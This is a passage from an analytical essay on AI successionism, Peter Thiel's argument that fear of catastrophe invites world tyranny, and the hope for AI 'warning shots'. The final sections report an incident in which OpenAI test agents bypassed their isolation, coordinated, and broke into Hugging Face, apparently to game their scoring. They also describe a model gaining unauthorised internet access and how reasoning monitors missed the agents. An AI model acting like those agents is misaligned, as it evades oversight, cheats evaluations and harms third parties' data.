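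Successionists can reply to the second group that if AIs go on to be happy, make art and do science, the things those philosophers are afraid of losing will survive. But an AI that killed everyone would inflict the same pain and cut short the same eight billion lives whether it went on to write symphonies or to make paperclips. *The standard case for delaying AI* concedes this when it qualifies its utilitarian argument by saying that extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. Faggella's image of the torch and the flame makes this harm easy to miss because it compares people to an object whose fate nobody minds.

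The distinction also shows that the word "extinction" is ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI. On that definition, an AI could kill every human being without making humanity extinct. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen even if one means only our species and the other includes any intelligent successor.

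### The conditions a successor would have to meet

Defenders of succession reply that critics have misread them. They say they use the word "worthy" deliberately, because they want a successor that meets certain conditions and they want succession to happen without violence. One commenter on Kulveit's essay thinks succession could preserve humanity and hopes it will. Others say they are only questioning whether humans must always be in charge, which is a reasonable question given the mixed record of human rulers.

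Alexander, who is not a successionist, gives the clearest list of conditions. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were distinct individuals rather than one enormous mind, and if they cared about art, philosophy and discovery for their own sake. He also wants them not to take over by force. He illustrates why these conditions matter with two stories. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, quarrel about politics, put up monuments and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks the default outcome lies somewhere between the two, and that the AIs he would happily hand the future to "won't appear by default".

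The conditions make succession easier to defend in principle but harder in practice. Kulveit complains that successionists often switch between the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, and the bold claim that the succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, will be good. Every argument above supports the modest claim at best. Faggella may well accept this, since he would not need to hold meetings about worthy successors if he thought any successor was acceptable. The AI company researcher on the hotel balcony seems to have required only that the successor has read our books.

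Suppose that each of Alexander's first three conditions for a good successor has an independent 50 per cent chance of being met. The chance that all three hold is then 12.5 per cent. In the threshold model, with the present worth 60 and the losses 30, as before, going ahead requires a 90 per cent chance of a good successor if the new world is worth 100, but only a 9 per cent chance if it is worth 1,000. Somebody who expects bliss across the galaxy can therefore admit that the odds are poor and still want to go ahead.

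But that calculation compares succession now with no succession ever. Suppose people could raise q to 50 per cent by spending a century learning how to build a better successor. Succession now is worth 0.125 × 1,000 − 30 = 95, and succession in a century is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 30 = 470. A one-in-six chance that humanity destroys itself while waiting, with the same loss of 30, lowers the second figure only to about 387. The better a successionist expects the new world to be, the more reason they have to wait. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks waiting would teach us nothing can reach the opposite answer, but a successionist who wants to hurry needs a reason other than how good the new world would be.

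### Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets aside whether it is true and asks why people adopt it. He starts with AI developers, who are in an awkward position. Most of them know the basic argument that people may not be able to control minds much more powerful than their own, yet they are working to build such minds and, like nearly everyone, want to think of themselves as good. Other discomforts add to this one. It is sad to imagine machines making human achievements irrelevant, and frightening to think about extinction. Nobody wants to be on the losing side of history, and people have learned from a lifetime of useful inventions that progress is good.

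Psychologists call this kind of tension cognitive dissonance, after Festinger's theory. Kulveit argues that ideas that relieve the tension tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Nobody has to design them, because people keep recombining old ideas and repeating the combinations that feel right. Successionism feels right to a worried developer because it turns the feared outcome into a noble one. In this view, the developer is a hero on the right side of history, and the future will be good even if there are no people in it. Kulveit says that other excuses are more common, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or the belief that the risk is small. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the work, and to grow as the machines improve.

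In the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He also thought that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Such an essay could describe how believing in almost certain doom can also be comforting, because more bad news no longer hurts and nobody can blame you for failing to prevent what was bound to happen. It could add that belonging to the few who understand the danger is flattering. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about what he called the doom memeplex, the cluster of ideas around AI catastrophe, and had made notes on it.

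Ngo's objection shows that the method cannot decide who is right about AI, since whether a belief is comforting or painful does not determine whether it is true. It does not show that Kulveit is wrong, and the counter-arguments in Kulveit's appendix have to be judged on their own merits. Another commenter made a more damaging criticism of the explanation itself, and argued that many successionists never feel fear or sadness about AI. If they assume that technology turns out well and do not dwell on the alternatives, as this commenter claimed, they have no discomfort for successionism to relieve.

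Kulveit presents no data, but researchers could test the idea by asking AI developers how dangerous they think AI is, how uneasy they feel about their own work, and whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be most common among people who are building more powerful AI and also think it very dangerous. It should be rarer among developers who think AI is safe, and among safety researchers who are just as frightened but don't think their own work adds to the danger. The main rival explanation is that people who already prize intelligence above everything else are drawn to AI as a career. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to question the same people over several years. If Kulveit is right, people should adopt successionism after they start the work and support it less strongly when they leave, whereas under the rival explanation they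 should have held the view all along.

A cheaper test would be an experiment. Researchers could show developers a strong argument about AI risk, then give half of them another way to feel better about themselves, such as describing something they had done to make their product safer. If successionism appeals to developers because it relieves their discomfort, that half should find it less attractive than the others do. Running the same experiment on safety researchers would address Ngo's complaint about fairness.

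The known cases don't settle the question. Moravec was writing about mind children in the 1980s, when few of his colleagues worried about AI, so he probably didn't invent the idea to ease his guilt. But Kulveit is explaining why the idea spreads, not where it came from, and he expects people to adopt old ideas when they need them.

### Whether the heirs can redeem the catastrophe

In a redemptive catastrophe narrative, those who inherit the better world can be nonhuman, and they must be if the narrative is secular and humans go extinct. Successionists praise the world that AI would inherit, and some of them also despise the present one. Kulveit quotes Faggella as writing that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and Critch's colleagues doubted that humanity deserved to survive.

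These views usually lack one part of the redemptive catastrophe narrative, the belief that collapse is necessary. Faggella's flame could pass to AI while people lived on comfortably. Page reportedly wanted digital minds to be free, and is not reported to have asked for people to die. Most successionists would accept human extinction if succession led to it. Sutton comes closer to the full narrative, because in his hypothetical case people are an obstacle to the best possible universe and removing them improves it, but he put this forward only as a possibility. The biologist at the symposium described something like an elect, the few who would make it through the merger, but did not say that the others had to perish for it to work. These people accept a catastrophe, but their published remarks contain no sign that any of them is trying to cause one.

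Most supporters of e/acc want to build AI quickly because they think it is safe. A successionist can agree with the most pessimistic safety researcher about how likely AI is to replace humanity and still object less to building it, because the successionist does not see every such outcome as a loss.

It is much harder to show that this view has changed what anyone does. Sutton does not run a large AI company. Page did, but Google had strong commercial reasons to invest in AI and might have bought DeepMind even under a chief executive who wanted humanity to survive. Critch worries about slower, less visible choices. He thinks that even if engineers learn to make AI obedient, successionists could use it to build industries that need no people as workers or customers, and that farming, medicine and the rest of the economy that keeps humans alive would then decline. He puts the chance of extinction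 by this route at 50 per cent, on top of a 35 per cent chance that humanity loses control of an early system.

These estimates are Critch's alone, and the first depends on a small minority getting its way for decades. A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of Critch's post, replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to notice in time and agree on what to do. Critch has responded to the danger by starting a company that helps patients collect their medical records and prepare for doctors' appointments, because healthcare exists to serve human beings.

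## Peter Thiel's argument that fear of catastrophe is the greater danger

Successionists are unusually calm about human extinction. Peter Thiel wants to avoid extinction, but he thinks other people's fear of it is even more dangerous. Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has argued since at least 2023 that fear of nuclear war, pandemics and AI will lead people to accept a world government that promises to keep them safe. He thinks this government may well be worse than those dangers, and he calls it the Antichrist, after the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before its end.

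### How fear could produce a world state

Thiel gave his fullest account in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He starts from two stories of the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist is a charismatic man who takes over the world. Thiel thinks neither story adequately explains his rise, because he wins mainly by giving hypnotic speeches. He thinks the atomic bomb provides the missing explanation, because once people can imagine the destruction of everything, they will give up almost anything to someone who offers "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. In his view, the Antichrist would therefore come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

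One example from the interview is *One World or None*, a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy. Another is a paper by Nick Bostrom on the possibility that someone will invent a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that only global governance and very thorough policing could prevent its use. Thiel agrees that complete safety would require these measures. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he says, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". A state with that power could use it for anything else, and nobody could escape by moving abroad.

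Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". At Oxford in 2023, he suggested that perhaps people should fear a totalitarian world state more than Armageddon, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe returned to the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in First Things. They argue that "One world or none?" has only one acceptable answer, since nobody wants no world. If people ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" instead, both options are plainly bad and a Christian can answer "Neither". Thiel and Wolfe offer little plan beyond hoping for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". In the Hoover interview, Thiel was a little more specific about globalisation,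 which he would neither end nor leave unmanaged. He wanted people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate the trade treaties, but he did not propose anything comparable for AI.

### Girard and the katechon

Thiel's distrust of a united humanity owes much to René Girard, a French Catholic thinker who taught at Stanford. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) explains Girard's central idea, that people want things because other people want them. Shared desires make them rivals, and the rivalry can spread until a whole community is fighting. Girard thought communities had traditionally restored peace by uniting against a single victim, the scapegoat, and that the Bible undermined this practice by showing that the victim was innocent. Thiel concludes that crowds go mad, and a world state would be the largest possible crowd, with nobody outside it to object.

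In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, the katechon (Greek for "that which withholds") is an unnamed force that delays the appearance of the lawless one, whom Christians usually identify with the Antichrist. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who sided with the Nazis, revived the idea in the twentieth century. Thiel thinks anti-communism served as the katechon during the Cold War. He regards the United States as a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist today, because it is the country best able to either resist a world state or run one.

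People who think they are holding back the Antichrist can justify terrible losses by what they prevent, just as people who expect paradise can justify them by what they will gain. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that Thiel spoke warmly of the old anti-communism, under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

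### "Legionnaires of the Antichrist"

Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, and recordings soon reached the press. He said that a few centuries ago the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist, but that in this century he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Gizmodo, he said the Antichrist would be someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on AI he had once funded. In the second lecture he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for world government in order to stop science.

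Thiel's charge is unfair to all three. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban building superintelligence, which would not affect most of medicine and physics. Thunberg's best-known demand is that politicians listen to scientists. Bostrom analysed a world government as one answer to a hypothetical weapon. The charge is also odd coming from an admirer of Girard, because naming a few people as servants of ultimate evil is how a crowd finds its scapegoats.

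Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026 and to Nashville that autumn. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) draws on recordings that Politico obtained of two of the Nashville talks. In them, Thiel said Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI because it was unpopular and attacking it would make them popular. He also said effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

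A wish to be popular may well motivate a politician, but it is a poor explanation for the companies that build AI. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Thiel could answer that effective altruists had persuaded them, or that leading companies like rules that burden smaller rivals, but neither answer would show that the three men were wrong about the danger.

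### Whether safety rules need a tyranny

International rules have so far required much less than a world government. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors check nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build bombs. The members have kept their own governments, taxes and armies. But North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. This partly supports Thiel, because a system that leaves countries free may be too weak to stop the most determined of them.

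How much policing AI would need depends on how hard it is to build. As long as the most capable models require enormous data centres and specialised chips, inspectors can monitor the data centres and chip factories without monitoring what everyone types. If someone could build a dangerous superintelligence on a laptop, Thiel's description would be much closer to the truth. His argument therefore gets stronger as AI takes less hardware to build, but so does the case for slowing AI down before that happens.

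Governments' tendency to keep powers they acquire in an emergency also supports Thiel's argument. Reason, a libertarian magazine, compares his lectures to *Crisis and Leviathan*, in which the economist Robert Higgs argued that crises make governments grow. Thiel's own example is the financial surveillance that followed the Patriot Act of 2001, which he says has made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". The risk that such powers will persist is a sensible reason to include expiry dates and a role for independent courts in any law on AI. It is a weaker reason to have no law, and most of the rules now under discussion are national rather than international.

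Thiel's claim that nobody worries about a world tyranny is wrong. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, contains a chapter on this threat by the economist Bryan Caplan. Even if everyone had neglected the threat, that would be a reason to study it more, but it wouldn't show how likely or how bad the threat is.

Thiel's argument depends most on how likely safety rules are to end in tyranny. He describes a way this could happen but does not estimate how often it would. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that unrestricted AI either kills everyone or leads to a world worth 100. Someone who expects the alternative to be a well-regulated world worth 60 should accept a risk of extinction of up to 40 per cent. Someone who expects the alternative to be a tyranny worth 10 should accept up to 90 per cent. But if regulation leads to tyranny only one time in twenty, it is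 worth 57.5 on average, and the limit is 42.5 per cent, only slightly higher than in the first case.

Thiel might reply that a tyranny could be worse than extinction. A world state would have no free neighbour to shelter refugees or show its subjects a better life, and he compares it to "East Germany with no escape". This is his best point, because West Germany's example did help to bring East Germany down. But extinction is permanent, while even a very stable tyranny might eventually fall.

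### Stagnation weighed against catastrophe

Unlike most supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), Thiel admits that the new technologies are dangerous, but he thinks it is "even more dangerous not to do them". If an economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects politics to become nastier and eventually totalitarian. The Nazis' rise during the Depression gives this some support, but the Depression was a severe slump that put millions of people out of work. A country that delayed its most powerful AI models by a few years would still have the rest of its economy, including the AI it had already built.

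Thiel could answer that AI is the only technology advancing fast enough to end the stagnation he sees everywhere else. If so, delaying it would do more harm, but that harm would still be some lost years of growth, whereas an AI that killed everyone would end growth altogether.

AI could also enable the tyranny Thiel fears, because a government could monitor every keystroke far more cheaply with AI than with human readers. Ross Douthat, a columnist for *The New York Times*, suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology. If a world state is the main danger, it seems strange to hurry the development of technology that would make it workable. *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026) describes this in its abstract as a paradox in Thiel's position, since he fears a global empire but proposes to restrain evil with technology.

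### Theologians and friends

The theologian Douglas Farrow thinks the dilemma is foreign to the Bible. He writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026) that the answer to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" can only be "both", because the Antichrist brings Armageddon about and perishes in it. Thiel partly agrees. He told the Hoover Institution that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first, his world state fails, and Armageddon follows anyway. On that reading, a world state would not even bring safety, which is another reason to oppose it, but it also means that people are not really choosing between the Antichrist and Armageddon.

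Farrow also objects that Thiel and Wolfe make the entrepreneur into a katechon who keeps technology moving too fast for any world power to capture, and that they show no interest in Jesus Christ. Christians who expect the Antichrist also expect Christ to return and defeat him, but the closest equivalent in *Voyages* is a victory by the hero of a Japanese comic about pirates.

Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas, has criticised Thiel's use of them. Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, traces the katechon to archaic, pre-Christian religion. In a companion article, he argued that Girard saw great danger in a new union of church and state and thought sincere faith was restraint enough. Thiel is more sympathetic to such a union. He called Mother Teresa a greater saint than the emperor Constantine, but said that part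 of him still preferred Constantine's Christianity. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* similarly argues that Girard's work cannot be used to supply a new religious justification of violence, because he spent his career taking such justifications apart. It is disputed whether Girard shaped Thiel's politics at all, and Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the case for a causal link unconvincing.

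Joe Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost twenty-five years, gives a friendlier reading in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He treats the biblical story as an old model that can help people think about new problems. This is a fair defence of the method. An atheist can understand "Antichrist" as shorthand for a tyrant who exploits fear, and then ask how likely such a tyrant is. But the word also implies that the tyrant is evil beyond comparison, which discourages the audience from weighing him against anything else.

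Critics have sometimes made Thiel's writing sound more extreme than it is. The National Catholic Reporter says he insinuated that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in 2026, Thiel and Wolfe raise the possibility that Francis's predecessor, Benedict XVI, believed Francis was one, but then say Benedict suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng instead, who sought world peace through a common ethics for all religions. They barely mention AI. They ask how people can "recover faith in the future" and complain that Benedict spoke too quietly about the end of the world, although Thiel thinks the Antichrist will talk about it constantly.

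### Business interests and publicity

Thiel would gain from lighter regulation. His firm, Founders Fund, has invested in OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Guardian's *The gospel according to Peter Thiel*, and Palantir holds large government contracts. Arc summarizes his San Francisco lectures as claiming that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) argues that Thiel fits his own description of the Antichrist rather well, given his wealth, influence and tools for watching citizens.

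None of this refutes him, and Amodei and Altman also have fortunes at stake but asked for a slowdown. His interests matter more to how he weighs the outcomes. When he explained to the Hoover Institution what troubled him about a world state, he wondered what its tax rates would be. In San Francisco he listed tax treaties among the features of an "Antichrist-like system". Someone worth tens of billions of dollars has much more to fear from a global tax authority than most people do, so others might reasonably rank that danger lower.

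The lectures were partly a publicity exercise. Thiel billed the San Francisco series as off the record, and *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him telling the audience that this was "a pretty good marketing shtick". *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* (Motycka) reports that he spoke in Nashville for about six hours over four Mondays without naming an Antichrist. But Thiel can promote an argument and also believe it. He has kept to the subject for years despite some ridicule, and his argument hardly changed between the Hoover interview and the leaked recordings. It is less clear how literally he means it, since he told his Hoover interviewer that he didn't know how literally to take the biblical accounts and that his framing might be too dramatic.

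### The "apocalypse" of January 2025

Ten days before Donald Trump returned to office, Thiel published an essay in the *Financial Times* called "A time for truth and reconciliation". In the opening, quoted in the newsletter Unpopular Front, Thiel recalls that Obama told his staff in 2016 that Trump's election was "not the apocalypse". Thiel agrees, but says Trump's second term would be an apocalypse in the original Greek sense of *apokálypsis*, an "unveiling". It would reveal the secrets of the "ancien regime", a term that originally referred to the French monarchy before the Revolution. According to Gizmodo, he meant secrets about matters such as the deaths of John F. Kennedy and the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

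Thiel wrote that these revelations "need not justify vengeance" and that reconstruction could go together with reconciliation. Unpopular Front reads this as a threat followed by a reassurance, and considers the combination typical of him. Thiel's essay does describe an old order giving way to something better, but this happens through a lost election and the exposure of secrets, and nobody has to die. His pun on a Greek word shouldn't be read as a wish for mass destruction.

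### The Apocalypse Ball

Founders Fund held the Apocalypse Ball, a costume party, at its Hereticon conference in Miami Beach in October 2024. Schwarz, whose idea of techno-eschatology treats apocalyptic language as a source of power and profit, finds the invitation ominous. Mike Solana, the firm's marketing chief, signed it, so it is not direct evidence of what Thiel believes. On the Founders Fund website, Solana calls the event "A party, for the most part", invites "the most dedicated doomers" along with the optimists, and offers a choice between black tie and "dress for dystopia". In a daily report from the conference, Solana (2024) welcomed readers to "the end times" and said he was hosting in a tuxedo and a Deadpool mask.

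Solana jokes, but his argument is serious. He rejects both the aim of reducing technological risk to almost nothing and the belief that technology can only do good. He writes that "we are at risk of the apocalypse, and that is good", because the danger comes with a time of great progress. He argues that every imagined disaster implies a new power: if people can ruin the climate by accident, they might learn to control the weather on purpose. This is true of some technologies, but people cannot benefit from a new power if the disaster kills them first.

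Solana then lists what is wrong with the present, from "rotting cities" to lonely men scrolling on their phones, and asks how much of it anyone should preserve. He follows this with his much-quoted remark about trying to destroy the world, then adds "Just a thought". Running down the present makes it seem that less would be lost if a gamble on the future failed, which makes the gamble more attractive, as the threshold model would predict. But he presents destruction as a risk of progress, never as the way to achieve it.

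### An end of the world to postpone

Thiel's argument is not a redemptive catastrophe narrative, because he does not want the present order to collapse, and a katechon exists to delay the end. He and Wolfe discuss a villain who does believe in redemptive catastrophe, the billionaire Adrian Veidt from the comic *Watchmen*, and call him "a type of Antichrist". Veidt kills millions of New Yorkers with a fake alien invasion so that the Americans and Soviets will unite in fear and live in peace.

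Thiel hopes for a better world, but his hopes do not depend on a disaster. In a 2015 essay quoted in the Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order*, he described an optimism that holds that chaos and nature "can and will be mastered", and he expects that mastery to come from technology. He also told the Hoover Institution that God would work everything out in the end, however badly people chose, though he added that human choices still matter. His warnings are closest to avertive apocalypticism, except that he sees two possible disasters and fears that people will end up in one while trying to avoid the other.

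The belief that fear of catastrophe is the greater danger can raise a person's tolerance of risk without any promise of renewal. Thiel only has to think that caution leads somewhere worse, not that AI is safe or that a glorious world will follow a catastrophe. It is uncertain whether theology made him more tolerant of risk, since a libertarian investor who had never read the Bible might also oppose AI regulation and world government. But Thiel was already an investor and an admirer of Girard when he gave money to Yudkowsky, so neither his financial interests nor his admiration for Girard can fully explain why he now counts Yudkowsky among the Antichrist's legions.

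## The hope that a limited AI disaster will bring safer AI

Thiel worries that frightened people will accept too much government. Many people who worry about AI fear instead that governments and companies will do too little until something frightens them. These people talk about, and some hope for, a "warning shot", a limited AI accident or misuse that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

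### Predicting, hoping and holding back

According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the head of one leading AI company had told him that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate AI. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* also reports this story from Russell. He doesn't name the executive, who may have been gloomily predicting that every other outcome would be worse rather than hoping for a disaster.

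Campaigners report the wish more directly. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most capable AI. She writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people on her own side keep telling her "we just have to hope for warning shots", which she calls callous. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, also reports that many people hope for one, and calls it "grim".

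Predicting a disaster is different from hoping for one. *Preparing for a warning shot* only predicts that pauses and mandatory oversight "may become discussable only after a concrete incident". Declining to prevent a small disaster because it might be useful goes further than hoping for one, and none of these writers recommends it.

The case for withholding a safety measure so that an AI accident can prompt reform depends on whether disasters make governments wiser. Suppose the measure would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people, but the accident would lead to better laws. With eight billion lives at stake, the accident would on average save more people than it killed if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8 million. By this reasoning, anyone who thinks a disaster would help even slightly should apparently let it happen. But if the accident started an arms race that raised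 the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million, the expected deaths would be twice the number killed in the accident itself. In either case, the victims would have no say in the decision.

The hope for a warning shot is a milder version of the redemptive catastrophe narrative. In both, argument alone cannot fix the present, so harm has to come before improvement. But the harm from a warning shot is limited, and the existing world survives it. People who hope for one want to save that world, so in the threshold model they value the present highly and would accept a small loss to keep it. Their view is closer to "the worse, the better", the theory that hardship wins recruits. It shares that theory's weakness, since frightened people may choose a different remedy from the one campaigners intended.

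### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". In Thomas Birkland's standard definition from the 1990s, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, it affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared how the United States Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters could push a problem up the agenda, but what Congress did next depended heavily on who was ready to argue for a change. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief when it discussed them.

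The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a good example of a disaster breaking a deadlock. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Legislators already knew the issues, and the spill gave them a reason to settle the argument. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguishes policy change from learning, since a legislature can pass a law after a disaster without understanding what went wrong.

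### Two accidents with the same valve

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, and they found the fault in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company did not send clearer instructions to its other customers.

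On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half the core melted. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody directly, but more than 100,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. By the end of the year the industry had founded an institute to inspect plants and share reports of incidents. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so the accident did not cause everything that followed.

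Chernobyl was preceded by a similar accident at another plant, as Three Mile Island was by the incident at Davis-Besse. In 1975 a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, near Leningrad, had an accident that revealed serious weaknesses in the design. According to a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Soviet authorities made only very limited changes, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the earlier accident. Soviet engineers corrected the worst faults after the explosion of 1986.

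In both countries, reform followed a large accident after people had learned almost nothing from a small one. The small accidents failed as warnings largely because the people who needed to know about them never heard, so this pattern gives less support than it seems to for the view that only a disaster will work. Three Mile Island also brought reform without mass death, so even someone who thinks a shock is necessary has no reason to want a disaster like Chernobyl.

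COVID-19 was much deadlier but brought less reform. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had urged colleagues to campaign against gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He saw the campaign as practice for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he pointed out that COVID-19 had killed millions of people without bringing a worldwide ban on this research, and that AI has far more money behind it.

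The pandemic is an imperfect test because scientists still dispute whether laboratory research caused it, so a ban was not clearly the remedy. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump did order a pause in federal funding for the riskiest experiments. Commenters on Soares's LessWrong post suggested harder problems that governments had handled better, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. But one commenter recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which is discouraging for a ban on AI.

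### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report.

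The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage. The company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Even so, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Incidents that did more harm than the July break-in had attracted less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, suggests that the July break-in had more effect partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. If that is right, the size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether people will respond to it.

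Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also ignored smaller warnings of its own. One of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how important this was, and the tests resumed.

### What followed, and what would have happened anyway

The table lists the main responses in order, with a judgement of how far the break-in caused each.

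| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | A House bill would let the government shut down risky AI models | Strong |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign a letter on pacing AI | Uncertain |
| 3 August | House subcommittee leaders and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Strong |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and announces new rules | Strong, but not the only cause |
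| September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | Uncertain |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Indirect, after another incident |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Strong |

The clearest effects were inside OpenAI. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also began to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI already had such monitors but hadn't run them on the tests that went wrong. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had since improved its monitors with hindsight, so the comparison is flattering. OpenAI also says it strengthened its safeguards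 partly because of how capable its next model, Astra, would be, so some of the new rules would probably have come anyway.

In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The August reforms had not prevented another escape, though the experience of July may have made OpenAI quicker to pause.

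The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so its organisers may well have started earlier. Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, but months before the break-in Russell had told NDTV that Amodei had said publicly that he wished he could stop. The July events probably made the call easier to defend, though they cannot explain why Amodei held the opinion.

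Congress was already working on AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill of 4 June that would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers. The break-in prompted the House proposal for a "kill switch", covered in Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes another bipartisan bill, which senators were negotiating in September, more to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a worried Anthropic researcher, than to the break-in.

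None of this had produced a binding federal law by the autumn. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In November Amodei was still asking for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

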